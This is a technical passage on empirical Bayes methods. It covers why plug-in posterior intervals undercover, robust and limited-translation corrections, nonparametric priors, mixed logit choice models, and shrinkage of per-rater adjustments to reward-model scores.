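The approximation is worst with a single person. If a developer fits both m and A to one measurement y, the marginal likelihood is a normal density with mean m and variance A + 1, evaluated at y. It is largest at m = y and A = 0, which centers the density on the measurement and makes its variance as small as possible. The plug-in posterior then puts all its probability on y, with a standard deviation of 0, whereas using the measurement without a prior would give a standard deviation of 1.

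Even a normal prior with two fitted numbers is flexible enough to produce the kind of collapse that the previous section described for a prior of unrestricted shape. Averaging over m avoids this. With a flat hyperprior on m and any fixed A, the posterior for a single person is N(y, 1), which is the measurement with its ordinary error. The prior adds nothing to the measurement because one person's answers contain no information about how that person compares with others.

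Adding a second person hardly helps. Maximizing the marginal likelihood over both hyperparameters gives A = 0 whenever the two measurements differ by less than 2, which happens 68% of the time when the true A is 1. When the fitted A is zero, the plug-in posterior places both people exactly at the midpoint of the two measurements.

The same collapse is common with ten people. Suppose the mean is known to be 0 and the true A is 0.5, so tastes have a standard deviation of 0.71. The moment estimate of A is the average squared measurement minus the noise variance, or S/10 − 1. S is distributed as 1.5 times a chi-squared variable with ten degrees of freedom, so the estimate is zero or negative when that variable is at most 6.67. This happens in about 24% of groups, and in those groups the estimate shows no differences between people even though their tastes differ.

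The system then sets A to zero. This gives sensible estimates, but it also makes the posterior variance zero. The system is now certain that all ten people are alike, and if it keeps that prior, no further answers from them will change that conclusion.

Everyone's interval fails at once in such a group. Morris notes that coverage is dependent across people because all the intervals rest on the same fitted mean and variance. An average coverage of 79% therefore includes some groups where nearly everyone's interval contains the true value and others where nobody's does, so the failures aren't spread evenly at about a fifth of users per group.

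### Evidence on plug-in intervals

Statisticians have known for decades that these intervals are too short. Polson and colleagues cite explicit calculations by Morris, by Laird and Louis (1987), and by Carlin and Gelfand (1990). In these calculations, the size of the shortfall depends on how precisely the data determine the hyperparameters. Laird and Louis also proposed a bootstrap correction.

Much of the later work concerns small-area estimation, which shrinks each district's noisy survey average toward a regression prediction. The standard plug-in interval for this method goes back to Cox in 1975. *A second-order efficient empirical Bayes confidence interval* (2014) attributes the interval's low coverage partly to ignoring uncertainty in both the regression coefficients and the prior variance. *Adaptively Transformed Mixed Model Prediction of General Finite Population Parameters* (2017)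 tested naive intervals on 500 simulated datasets of 30 areas each and found coverage below the nominal level in every area. The paper gives the coverage error as order 1/N, where N is the number of areas, so doubling the number of areas should roughly halve the error.

*Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals* (2022) says that empirical Bayes analyses still too often ignore the uncertainty in the estimated prior.

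*Compound decisions and empirical Bayes via Bayesian nonparametrics* has the most detailed figures, for priors much more flexible than a normal distribution. In one set of simulations, the true values came from a normal distribution and the method fitted a prior of any shape by maximum likelihood. With 200 cases, plug-in 95% intervals covered 71% of the true values when their variance equaled the noise variance, and 45% when it was a tenth of the noise variance. With 1,000 cases, coverage rose only to 79% and 56%. A hierarchical version covered 94% to 98% in the same four settings, with about equally accurate point estimates.

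Uncertainty about the prior can't explain all of that gap. A prior fitted with no restriction on its shape consists of a few separate points, so the plug-in posterior puts all its probability on those points, and its intervals depend on where they fall. If the method had fitted only a mean and a variance to 1,000 cases, with the true variance equal to the noise variance, coverage would have been very close to 95%.

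The paper also reports simulations based on estimates of fifteen adult outcomes, covering income and incarceration in several groups, for children who grew up in different US census tracts. The plug-in method's 95% intervals contained the true value between 50.2% and 88.6% of the time, depending on the outcome, compared with 94.5% to 98.4% for the hierarchical method. The hierarchical intervals were typically only 10% to 20% wider. The two methods were almost equally accurate, so a developer who compared them on squared error would have had no reason to prefer either.

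Coverage was lowest, at 50.2%, for incarceration among white men, where tracts differed little compared with the noise. Each tract's posterior then depends mostly on the prior, and an error in the prior makes up much of the total error. Both methods also assumed a model that was slightly wrong for these data, which may have lowered the plug-in figures further.

A comparison of two real tracts shows how this affects a decision. The outcome is the chance that a Black child from a lower-income family reaches the top fifth of family incomes. For a tract in Richmond, California, the raw estimate was 0.144 with a standard error of 0.079. Despite this noise, the plug-in 95% interval ran only from 0.095 to 0.102, while the hierarchical interval ran from 0.073 to 0.111. The plug-in posterior gave odds of 128 to 1 that the Richmond tract had better prospects than one in Englewood, New Jersey, while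 the hierarchical posterior gave odds of 12 to 1.

The analysis used 10,056 tracts, so a large dataset does not always prevent the problem. This plug-in method estimates a separate prior variance for each level of noise, and relatively few tracts have noise near the extremes. It subtracts the noise variance from the observed variance, as in the ten-person example, and sets a small positive minimum for the result. When the two variances are close, a slight error in either changes the estimate greatly.

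### What makes the fault large or small

The previous section gave the extra squared error from estimating the prior when the noise variance is 1. Morris's general formula brings together the main influences on the size of the fault. With V for the noise variance and r for the number of fitted coefficients in the prior mean (one for a group average), the extra error, as a fraction of the error with a known prior, is

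(r + 2)V / (N·A).

The posterior variance under a known prior leaves out the error added by fitting the prior. As a fraction of the total, this added error falls with more people, more data per person (which lowers V) and larger true differences between people (a higher A), and it rises with the number of coefficients. With 100 people, V = 1 and A = 0.5, fitting a group average adds 6% to the error. Letting the average also depend on ten characteristics of each user raises this to 26%.

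Coverage can fall far more than this fraction suggests. With ten people, a known mean and A = V, the fraction is 20%. An interval that was always too short by that much would still cover about 93%, but the plug-in interval fitted by marginal likelihood covers 79% because its width varies between groups. In 11% of groups, the fitted variance is zero and the interval has no width.

The table gives the average coverage of plug-in 95% intervals for a new person when the mean is known, the true distribution of tastes is normal and the system fits A by marginal likelihood.

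| People used to fit the prior | A = 0.1V | A = 0.5V | A = V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 67% | 79% |
| 100 | 67% | 92% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 95% | 95% |

Only the ratio of A to V matters here, so collecting ten times as many answers from each person moves a system from the first column to the last. With ten people, that raises coverage from 50% to 79%. Collecting the same total number of answers by adding people instead, for a hundred in all, raises it to 67%. Both changes make the prior more precise, but more answers per person also make each estimate depend less on the prior.

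Preference systems are often near the left of the table because they have a few noisy answers from each person. A system with many users may still be safe if its prior is simple. But θ_i is usually a list, and a normal prior over ten tastes has ten means and 55 variances and covariances to estimate, compared with the single variance in the table. For priors of unrestricted shape, *Compound decisions and empirical Bayes via Bayesian nonparametrics* cites a result that the coverage error may shrink only logarithmically with the number of cases. Going from a thousand users to a million would then only halve the error.

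## When the prior has the wrong shape or pools unlike people

With one taste and a million users, a developer knows m and A almost exactly. The plug-in and hierarchical posteriors then nearly agree, but both can still be wrong because they assume that tastes follow a normal distribution. If that assumption is false, adding more users does not shrink the resulting error.

### Many indifferent people and a few intense ones

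Suppose 85% of users don't care whether answers are brief or detailed, so their taste is 0. The other 15% care a lot, half with a taste of 1 and half with a taste of −1. The mean is 0 and the variance A is 0.15. With a noise variance of 1, the weight on a person's own data is 0.15/1.15, or 0.13, and a normal prior gives a 95% interval of 0.13y ± 0.71.

This interval contains the true taste of nearly every indifferent user. For a user with a taste of 1, it contains the true taste only if the measurement exceeds 2.24, which happens 11% of the time. Average coverage is therefore 87%, but the misses are concentrated among users who have a preference worth learning.

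The stated variance is correct here, because the expected squared error, w² + (1 − w)²A, depends on the distribution of tastes only through its variance and equals the posterior variance of 0.13. But the errors are not normal. If they were, 5% would be larger than 1.96 standard deviations, but 13% are. A hyperprior on m and A can't correct this, since both values are already right, and neither can fitting the prior to other people.

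Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2022) show in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* that, for some distributions of taste, a nominal 95% interval built on a normal prior covers only 74% of people. This is easiest to see when noise is much larger than the differences between people. Each person's own data then gets almost no weight, so everyone's estimate is close to the group mean and everyone's interval is roughly that mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of taste. Coverage is the share of people whose tastes fall inside that interval. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/1.96², or 26%, of any population can be 1.96 standard deviations or more from its mean, so coverage can't fall below 74%. In the worst case, 74% of people are exactly at the mean and the rest are just outside the interval.

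By the same argument, a nominal 90% interval covers at least 63% of people. For nominal levels below about 68%, the minimum is zero, because half of the people could be exactly one standard deviation above the mean and the other half exactly one below, and a narrower interval would miss them all.

The danger is smaller when each person's own data gets more weight. The next table applies the paper's worst-case formula to several weights.

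| Weight on a person's own data | Lowest possible average coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% |
| 0.3 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 85% |
| 0.01 | 79% |
| Approaching 0 | 74% |

Armstrong and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that a prior with the wrong shape reduces coverage by less than five percentage points when the weight is at least 0.3. The original ten-person example has a weight of 0.5, well above this threshold, but a system with one or two noisy answers from each user may fall below it.

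### Widening the interval

Their repair keeps the shrunken estimate and changes only the interval around it. It begins with the bias that shrinkage causes. For a person with taste θ, the estimate wy has an average of wθ, so its bias is −(1 − w)θ, and its standard deviation is w. The ratio of the two is

b = −(1 − w)θ / w = −θ / A.

An interval of the form wy ± χw misses this person's taste with probability

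r(b, χ) = Φ(−χ − b) + Φ(−χ + b),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Nobody knows b for any particular person, but its average square across people is 1/A, which the data do reveal. The method considers every distribution of b with that average square and finds the one that produces the most misses. It then raises χ, the critical value, until even this distribution produces misses only 5% of the time.

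In the example, the normal prior corresponds to a χ of 5.4. Guarding against every distribution with the same variance raises it to 9.7, which is more protection than most populations need. Armstrong and colleagues therefore also estimate the kurtosis of tastes, the fourth moment divided by the squared variance, which measures how much of the variance comes from a few extreme people. The kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and 6.7 in the example, and adding this constraint lowers χ to 7.5.

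| 95% interval | Half-width | Coverage, indifferent users | Coverage, users who care | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw measurement | 1.96 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Normal prior | 0.71 | over 99% | 11% | 87% |
| Robust, variance only | 1.26 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Robust, variance and kurtosis | 0.97 | over 99% | 79% | 97% |

If tastes are normal, the version with both moments is at most 11.4% longer than the interval from a normal prior, as long as the weight is at least 0.1. At smaller weights, it can be up to 39% longer.

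The paper's simulations used six distributions of true values at four signal-to-noise ratios. With normal noise and 100 to 500 units, the lowest average coverage in any setting was 91.8% for the robust intervals and 79.2% for the normal-prior ones. But when each unit's estimate came from ten observations with skewed errors, the robust intervals' coverage fell to 87.8%, because they allow for any shape of prior but not any shape of noise. This matters for preference data, since an estimate of a person's taste for brevity based on three choices between pairs of answers is far from normally distributed.

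One application of the correction uses estimates by the economists Chetty and Hendren of how a year of childhood in each of 595 American commuting zones affects a child's later income rank. For children from poorer families, the average weight on a zone's own estimate was only 0.09. Nominal 90% intervals from a normal prior had an average half-width of 0.12 percentile points, but given the estimated moments they could miss the true effect up to 23% of the time. The robust intervals' average half-width was 0.20, 58% larger but a quarter of the raw intervals' 0.79. In income, the robust half-width is about $160 a year and the raw one $643. The kurtosis estimate, 778, was too large to narrow the robust intervals.

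These intervals use estimates of the variance and kurtosis, so their coverage is guaranteed only as the number of people grows. Armstrong and colleagues report good coverage with more than about 100 people. The basic version also assumes that people with little data vary as much as people with a lot, and Brown's baseball players violated an assumption of this sort. Armstrong and colleagues address this by estimating the moments for each person from others with similar characteristics and similar noise.

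### Average coverage and the person who pays for it

The robust interval guarantees average coverage whatever the distribution of tastes, but not coverage for each person. In the table above, its coverage is 79% for users who care, even though it meets the average guarantee.

Widening the intervals further would eventually cover everyone, but it would give up most of what shrinkage gained. A result going back to Pratt (1961) implies that if a 95% interval must cover each person 95% of the time, its expected length can be at most 15% shorter than the raw interval's, even if the designer happens to have tuned it to the true tastes. A robust interval can be a quarter as long as the raw one only because it covers some people less than 95% of the time.

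Those are largely the same people whose estimates shrinkage makes worse. For a person at distance d from the group mean, the expected squared error is w² + (1 − w)²d², compared with 1 for the raw measurement. When w is one half, shrinkage increases the expected error for anyone more than 1.73 from the mean, which is about 8% of people if tastes are normal with a variance of 1. Armstrong and colleagues find that their variance-only interval's coverage falls below the nominal level at nearly the same distance. They conclude that average coverage is suitable in the cases where shrinkage is. It is the wrong criterion when we care about one particular person or whoever has the largest true value.

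*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* reports a simulation of ten cases, nine with true values between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth at 4. Over 1,000 simulated datasets, James–Stein shrinkage toward zero lowered the average squared error for each of the first nine cases and cut the total across all ten from 10.12 to 8.13. For the tenth case, the error rose from 1.08 to 2.04. This outlier also reduced the benefit to the others. It contributes 16 of the 24.9 in the sum of the squared true values, which makes the group look more varied than the other nine are and weakens the shrinkage for every case.

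The traditional reply to this problem is the limited-translation estimator, which Efron and Morris proposed in the 1970s. It shrinks as usual but never moves an estimate more than D noise standard deviations from the person's own measurement. With a known mean of 0 and weight B,

estimate of θ = By if |y| ≤ D/(1 − B), and otherwise y moved a distance D toward zero.

With B = 1/2 and D = 1, only two estimates in the original ten-person example change. The person at 2.7 gets 1.70 instead of 1.35, and the person at −2.3 gets −1.30 instead of −1.15.

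When the prior is known, Stein's identity implies that nobody's expected squared error can exceed 1 + D², however unusual their tastes. Without the limit, the error grows with the square of the person's distance from the group. If tastes are normal with A = 1, a limit of D = 1 loses about 6% of the total reduction in error from shrinkage and caps each person's expected squared error at 2. Lowering the cap to 1.25 requires D = 0.5 and loses 28%. In the baseball data, D = 1 moves Roberto Clemente's estimate from .294 to .334, much closer to his later average, but loses about 10% of the overall gain.

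Koenker and Gu (2026), in *A Note on Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, show that limited translation also follows from distrust of the normal prior. They start from Hodges and Lehmann's 1952 proposal to minimise average error under a prior while capping the error for any true value. This is equivalent to assuming that a fraction of people come from another, unknown distribution and guarding against the worst possible one. With a normal prior, a slightly relaxed version of the problem leads exactly to limited translation. The full solution is a smoother curve that stays close to it.

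Limited translation helps people whose measurements are far from the group. It can't help an unusual person whose few answers happened to look ordinary, and it doesn't provide an interval.

### Pooling people who differ in a known way

Clemente's estimate went wrong partly because the prior treated all 18 players as exchangeable, although baseball fans already knew that he was an exceptional hitter. An estimate that draws on data from other people needs data from suitable people, a difficulty Efron sums up in the question "Which others?"

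Suppose 10% of an assistant's users are lawyers checking contracts, with tastes centered on −2, and everyone else's tastes center on 0. Within each group the variance is 0.25, and the noise variance is 1. A developer who pools everybody finds a mean of −0.2 and a variance of 0.61, most of which comes from the gap between the groups. The weight is 0.38, and the results look like this:

| | Squared error, pooled prior | Squared error, separate priors | Coverage of 95% interval, pooled prior |
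|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 1.49 | 0.20 | 57% |
| Other users | 0.26 | 0.20 | 98% |
| Everyone | 0.38 | 0.20 | 94% |

For lawyers, the pooled prior is worse than no prior, because the raw measurements alone have an error of 1. Average coverage is still 94%, so a developer who checked only average coverage would see almost nothing wrong. The weight also satisfies the 0.3 rule of thumb, but that rule concerns only average coverage.

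If the developer has recorded who is a lawyer, following Lindley and Smith's advice to treat each group separately solves the problem. For a numerical characteristic, a regression line can replace the group mean. In Efron's example, kidney function declines with age among 157 healthy volunteers. The James–Stein estimate for each volunteer combines their own score with the prediction for their age, and the formula uses N − 4 instead of N − 3 because a line has one more coefficient than a mean. Armstrong and colleagues include the same regression step in their method, and the resulting intervals keep their average coverage among people with the same recorded characteristics. A developer worried that coverage differs between men and women can add gender to the regression. However, each added characteristic increases the error from fitting the prior, as the earlier formula showed, and the mean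 of only three lawyers is a poor estimate of what lawyers want.

These methods only work if someone has recorded the relevant group. A person's coverage depends on how far their taste lies from the regression's prediction for them, and that distance can't be determined from the data for any individual. A more flexible prior helps only a little. For a lawyer measured at exactly −2, the pooled normal prior gives an estimate of −0.88. The true two-humped distribution of tastes, with occupation unrecorded, gives −0.97, because a measurement of −2 is still more likely to come from one of the many other users than from a lawyer. With occupation recorded, the estimate is −2. The two-humped prior does represent the uncertainty better, since its posterior puts a 35% probability on the person being a lawyer, with a taste near −2, and 65% on a taste near −0.4.

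### Estimating the shape from the data

A developer who doubts that tastes are normally distributed can try to estimate their distribution without assuming a shape. The standard method is the nonparametric maximum likelihood estimator, which Kiefer and Wolfowitz introduced in 1956. It picks the prior with the highest marginal likelihood among all possible distributions. Modern software solves this quickly because the problem is convex, so any local maximum is also a global maximum.

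*Comment: Bayes, Oracle Bayes, and Empirical Bayes* (Laird, 2019) gives an example, from surgery and anesthesia, of the separate points that such a fit produces. Thirteen randomised trials each compared the cure rate of a new treatment with that of the standard one. The fitted prior had just three points: a loss of 5 percentage points with probability 45%, a gain of 4 points with probability 50% and a gain of 21 points with probability 6%. The researchers liked this answer because it showed that innovations usually make little difference and occasionally succeed. Laird agrees that such a sparse prior can be useful for describing a population, but finds it unattractive for estimating individual effects.

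For point estimates, the sparseness matters less. When the noise is normal with variance 1, the posterior mean is

y + f′(y)/f(y),

where f is the density of the measurements. This is known as Tweedie's formula, and it resembles the formula that Robbins found for counts. It requires only the height and slope of a curve that the measurements trace directly, so an estimate of the taste distribution can be rough and still produce good posterior means.

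Accurate intervals depend on more detail about the distribution, and noise blurs that detail. In the population where 85% of users are indifferent, the tastes have a kurtosis of 6.7, but the measurements have a kurtosis of only 3.06. It would take about 25,000 people for the difference from the normal value of 3 to reach two standard errors. A developer with a few thousand users could plot the measurements, see a convincing bell curve and still have intervals that cover only 11% of the people who care. Collecting ten times as many answers from each user would help much more directly, because intervals from the same normal prior would then cover 66% of those people and 94% of users overall.

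Xie (2026), in *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, proves that the logarithmically slow improvement described earlier is unavoidable for the endpoints of posterior intervals if the developer assumes only that the prior is somewhat smooth. This limit doesn't apply to posterior means because they average smoothly over tastes, while an endpoint depends on exactly how much probability lies to one side of it. In Xie's simulations, nonparametric intervals did better than this rate suggests, staying near their nominal coverage when the prior wasn't normal. Intervals that assumed a normal prior were usually the shortest but could cover far too little. The robust intervals that use only the variance were the longest and often covered more than needed.

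Faster learning requires a further assumption. Kim and Sen (2026), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation and Inference via Smooth Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood*, assume that the distribution of tastes is some unknown distribution blurred by a normal one, and they estimate the amount of blur from the data. The fitted prior is then a smooth curve, and its error falls as a power of the number of people. In one simulation, half the true values were centered on −2 and half on 2, with a variance of 1 within each group. The method's 95% sets had an average length of about 3.31, compared with 3.92 for raw intervals, while a normal prior with the correct variance would give 3.58. If the true distribution has no such normal component, the error is guaranteed to fall only at the slow logarithmic rate. The data can't rule this out, because they can put an upper limit on the amount of blur but no useful lower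 limit.

### Inference about a group and about one person

Some of this work estimates quantities for groups of people, whereas a user would ask about one person. Ignatiadis and Wager (2019), in *Bias-Aware Confidence Intervals for Empirical Bayes Analysis*, construct intervals for quantities such as the posterior mean, which is the average taste among everybody who measures at 2.7, or the share of those people who truly prefer brief answers. Their method corrects a rough first estimate with an average over the data, chosen to balance variance against the worst possible bias, and the interval accounts for both. The worst case depends on a class of plausible priors that the user has to specify, and Ignatiadis and Wager advise trying several classes.

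Intervals that leave out the bias can fail badly. In one of their simulations, with 10,000 observations, 70% of the true values clustered tightly around −0.2 and the rest spread more widely around 0. For some measurements, nominal 90% intervals from a flexible fitted prior almost never contained the correct probability that the true value was positive. The fitted prior had slightly the wrong shape, and the intervals accounted only for its random variation. The same procedure worked well in a second simulation with two well-separated clusters, but a user could not have told from the procedure which case applied. According to *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025), the finished framework offers two kinds of interval. One is valid for any number of observations and for many questions at once. The other is shorter, but its guarantee holds only for large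 samples and one question at a time.

Peter Hoff's comment on this work, *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals*, separates the two questions with an example from insurance. An insurer that charges the same premium to everyone with two claims last year needs to know the average risk of those customers, so an interval for that average is appropriate. A student who answered 14 of 20 test questions correctly wants to know their own ability. With enough students, the interval for the average ability of everyone who scored 14 shrinks to zero width, but each student's own ability remains uncertain because the test has only 20 questions. An assistant choosing a default answer length for all users with a similar history is in the insurer's position. If it states how sure it is about what one user wants, it needs an interval for that user's own preference.

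Hoff adds that the outlying cases, which posterior intervals cover badly, may be the most concerning ones, such as weak students or counties with dangerous levels of radon. He describes an alternative that goes back to Pratt in 1963. It considers only intervals with 95% coverage for every true value and picks the one with the smallest expected width under the prior. A wrong prior then makes the intervals wider but doesn't change their coverage. Yu and Hoff extended the method to many groups in 2018, estimating each group's prior from the other groups' data.

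They tested it on radon measurements from 916 homes in 82 Minnesota counties. The new intervals were narrower than the standard ones in 77 counties, and the standard intervals were 30% wider on average. This exceeds Pratt's 15% limit, but that limit assumes that the noise variance is known, and here it had to be estimated from a handful of homes per county. If measurements within a county are normally distributed, as the method assumes, each county's interval has 95% coverage whether or not the county resembles the rest of the state.

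## Fitted priors in consumer choice models and reward-model ratings

Marketing and transport researchers have fitted priors to people's choices since the 1990s. In surveys, they have each respondent choose among a few products or routes several times, then use the same answers to estimate both how tastes vary across the population and what each respondent wants. Their usual model is the mixed logit, which Akinc and Vandebroek (2017) describe as the standard way to analyse choices in marketing, transport and health economics.

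### Estimating everyone's tastes from one survey

The mixed logit extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options and to people who differ. Each option j has a list of attributes x_j, such as its price, and person i has a list of tastes θ_i, one for each attribute. The reward of an option is the sum of its attributes multiplied by the person's tastes, written θ_i·x_j, and

P(i picks j) = exp(θ_i·x_j) / Σ_k exp(θ_i·x_k).

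With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The tastes follow a population distribution, often normal, with hyperparameters η. The marginal likelihood of one person's choices y_i1, y_i2 and so on is

∫ Π_t P(y_it | θ) p(θ | η) dθ.

This integral has no closed form, so the software draws many possible lists of tastes from the prior, computes the probability of the person's choices under each, and averages the results. It then searches for the hyperparameters that make everybody's choices most probable. To estimate one person's tastes, it weights such draws by the probability of that person's choices under each. The weighted draws represent the plug-in posterior.

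*Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit* (Revelt and Train, 1999) applied this to a survey of 361 American electricity customers. Each customer made 8 to 12 choices among four hypothetical suppliers, which differed in price, contract length and how well known the company was. In the best-fitting model, the average customer would pay about 0.24 cents more per kilowatt-hour for a contract one year shorter. The standard deviation across customers was 0.44 cents, which implies that 29% prefer longer contracts. After counting the first customer's own choices, the model estimated that he was one of these and would pay about 0.2 cents more for an extra year.

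Marketing researchers more often use hierarchical Bayes. *Bayesian Statistics and Marketing* (Rossi and Allenby, 2003) explains the simulation behind it. Each round draws every person's tastes given their choices and the current hyperparameters, then draws new hyperparameters given those tastes. After many rounds, the draws represent the joint posterior, in which each choice counts once. Like I. J. Good, Rossi and Allenby treat empirical Bayes as an approximation to this calculation.

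In *On the Similarity of Classical and Bayesian Estimates of Individual Mean Partworths*, Huber and Train (2000) compared classical and Bayesian estimates of individual customers' tastes and found them virtually equivalent. They concluded that the choice between the two methods is a matter of convenience and philosophy. Hierarchical Bayes is still in commercial use. The survey-software company Sawtooth Software published a new explanation of the method's shrinkage for customers in July 2026.

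The prior matters a lot in these studies because each person provides little data. Rossi and Allenby say that records of household purchases rarely include more than 20 observations per household in most product categories. Many households never buy some of the brands, and then their purchases alone usually don't give a finite estimate of their tastes. The same problem arises with the person who chose the briefer answer three times out of three.

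### Predicting a choice left out of the fit

Revelt and Train kept each customer's last choice out of the fitting and measured the probability the model gave to the supplier the customer picked. Guessing among four suppliers would give 0.25. The fitted prior alone gave an average of 0.35, and the plug-in posterior gave 0.52. Averaging over the uncertainty in the hyperparameters, which approximates hierarchical Bayes, gave 0.50. In that version, using a customer's earlier choices raised the probability for 260 customers, by 0.26 on average, and lowered it for 101, by 0.12 on average.

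The plug-in posterior's slightly higher score isn't evidence that its stated uncertainty is better, because the score is the average probability given to the chosen option, and overconfidence can raise it. Suppose somebody picks A over B 70% of the time. A forecaster who states 70% will score 0.58 on average, while one who claims to be certain of A will score 0.70. In the electricity survey, the highest score, 0.56, went to a version that treated each customer's estimated tastes as exactly right. Revelt and Train suggest that their formulas may overstate the uncertainty, or that the lower scores may follow from the curvature of the probability formula, but the score can't be used to determine which explanation is right.

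*Flexibility without foresight* (Hess and van Cranenburgh, 2025) used two case studies, one of real choices and one of survey answers, to test models in which tastes vary across people. These models fitted the data better than models with a single set of tastes, but they forecast better only when they used each person's posterior. Knowing how tastes vary therefore helps prediction mainly when the system also has some choices from the person it is predicting.

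### How accurate is the stated uncertainty?

Nobody observes a person's true taste, so predicting held-out choices doesn't show whether an interval for that taste contains the true value. Revelt and Train also ran a simulation in which the true tastes were known. Each customer chose repeatedly among three options, and the tastes had a variance of 1.

| Choices per customer | Average error in an estimated taste | Error implied by the posterior variance |
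|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The last column is calculated from how much the estimates varied across customers. With ten choices, the variance of the estimates was 0.68, so the average posterior variance must have been about 0.32. If the posteriors are roughly normal, this implies an average error of 0.45, which matches the simulation. The stated uncertainty was therefore accurate, but the simulation used the true hyperparameters, in which case a Bayesian posterior is guaranteed to be calibrated. The simulation doesn't show whether the posterior stays calibrated when the hyperparameters are fitted.

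In the electricity survey, treating the fitted hyperparameters as known was probably a minor flaw. The estimated standard deviation of customers' taste for their local utility was 1.75, with a standard error of 0.14, so the 361 customers gave a much more precise estimate than the ten people in the earlier example would have. The shape of the prior is less certain. Rossi and Allenby warn that a normal prior pulls unusual customers strongly toward the center and can hide a split between two groups of customers, so they recommend a mixture of several normal distributions. This problem may not always be serious in practice. *Multimodal preference heterogeneity in choice-based conjoint* cites a 2002 study in which the model with a normal prior performed quite well even when the distribution of tastes had several peaks.

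Revelt and Train propose checking the fitted prior's shape by comparing it with the average of all customers' posteriors, which should match it if the model is correct. They compare means and standard deviations, and treat a close match as a sign that the model is well specified. But when a developer fits a normal prior by maximum likelihood, the means and variances have to match, whatever the true distribution of tastes. In the ten-person example, the plug-in estimates have an average square of 0.5 and each posterior has a variance of 0.5. These add up to 1, the fitted value of A, and the same match would occur with any other ten measurements that gave a fitted value above zero. Comparing the full shapes of the two distributions can reveal a problem that comparing means and variances would miss.

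Later work on these models looks more closely at estimates for individuals. *Individual-specific point and interval conditional estimates of latent class logit parameters* (Sarrias and Daziano, 2018) covers interval estimates for models in which people belong to a few classes with different tastes. *Individual-specific posterior distributions from Mixed Logit models* (2020) uses simulation to study diagnostic checks and warns of the risks of individual estimates.

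### Adjusting a reward model to each rater

PEBS, Raj's method for raters who use a scale differently, applies a fitted prior to reward-model scores. It leaves the reward model itself unchanged and adds a rating-scale adjustment for each rater:

score that rater j gives to answer x = a_j · r(x) + b_j + noise.

Here r(x) is the reward model's score for the answer. The slope a_j is the number of rating points that rater j adds for each extra unit of reward, and the offset b_j is the rating they would give an answer with zero reward.

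The method first fits a separate line to each rater's ratings. If the noise in a single rating has variance σ² and the rater has n_j ratings, the error variance of the fitted slope is

V_j = σ² / (n_j · variance of r(x) over the answers that rater j saw).

A slope is therefore uncertain if the rater supplied few ratings or saw only answers with similar rewards. PEBS then estimates how much the true slopes vary across raters by subtracting the average V_j from the variance of the fitted slopes. If the result is negative, it uses zero. Finally, it uses the weight A/(A + V_j) from the section on shrinkage to shrink each slope toward a group average that gives more weight to precisely measured slopes. It treats the offsets the same way.

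Raj tested PEBS on PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers from 0 to 100, using the 1,394 raters with at least six ratings. The fitted standard deviation of the offsets was about 11 points, and the noise in a single rating had a standard deviation of 23.5 points. A rater's estimate therefore keeps about 56% of the measured distance from the group's average offset with six ratings, and 81% with 20.

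The next table gives the typical error (the root mean squared error) in predicting ratings that were left out of the fit.

| Adjustment | Error, in rating points | Change from shared adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line shared by all raters | 25.52 | |
| Separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Separate lines with shrinkage (PEBS) | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Most of the improvement comes from fitting a separate line for each rater. Shrinkage accounts for 0.40 of the 2.19 points by which PEBS beats the shared line, although shrinkage did better than separate fits for 77% of raters. The gain over the shared line was smaller in stricter tests: 7.55% when PEBS predicted each rater's later ratings from their earlier ones, and 5.88% when it predicted ratings in a conversation it had not seen. P-GenRM, the personalised reward model, achieved 8.13% in the second test, but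 it requires extra computation for each prediction.

Shrinkage matters more when raters supply little data. PEBS beats the shared line once each person has given five ratings, whereas separate fits need 20 to match the shared line. With about three ratings, PEBS does worse than the shared line, and Raj advises using the shared line until a rater has supplied five.

Raj attributes this dip to the trade-off between bias and variance, but shrinkage with the correct weight always has a lower expected error than the group average. The fitted weights must therefore be wrong for people with three ratings. This may be because a line fitted to three points is often extremely imprecise, which makes it hard to separate real differences between raters from noise.

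### Where the gain comes from

PEBS predicts ratings better, but it doesn't improve predictions of which of two answers a rater prefers, because an upward-sloping line keeps the answers in the same order. Accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with and without shrinkage. If the reward model scores detailed answers higher, PEBS will still predict that somebody who wants brief answers prefers the detailed one. PEBS estimates how people use the rating scale and how strongly their ratings follow the shared reward.

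Most of the gain on PRISM comes from the offsets. Shrinking only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, and shrinking only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. The gain from offsets persisted even when Raj scrambled the rewards, since a generous rater gives high scores whatever the reward model predicts. Offsets cancel when the same rater compares two answers, so the 5.7% fall in the Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs must come from the slopes, and the median change was close to zero. On PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, shrinking either the offsets or the slopes alone increased the error, but shrinking both reduced it by 9.66%.

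Raj also used the adjusted rewards to relabel preference pairs and trained new language models on the relabeled pairs. Accuracy on pairs from new users rose by 8.81 percentage points for one model and 12.90 for another. It is unclear how much shrinkage contributed, since the unadjusted rewards would pick the same winner in each pair whenever the slope is positive.

### The raters who lose

PEBS predicted worse than the shared line for 392 of the 1,394 raters (28.1%). By coincidence, the proportion was almost the same in the electricity survey, where the model predicted 101 of 361 customers less accurately once it counted their own choices. Some of these losses are unavoidable. In the ten-person model with A = 1 and a known prior, for 35% of people the posterior mean is further from their true taste than the group average is, because noise sometimes pushes a measurement in the wrong direction.

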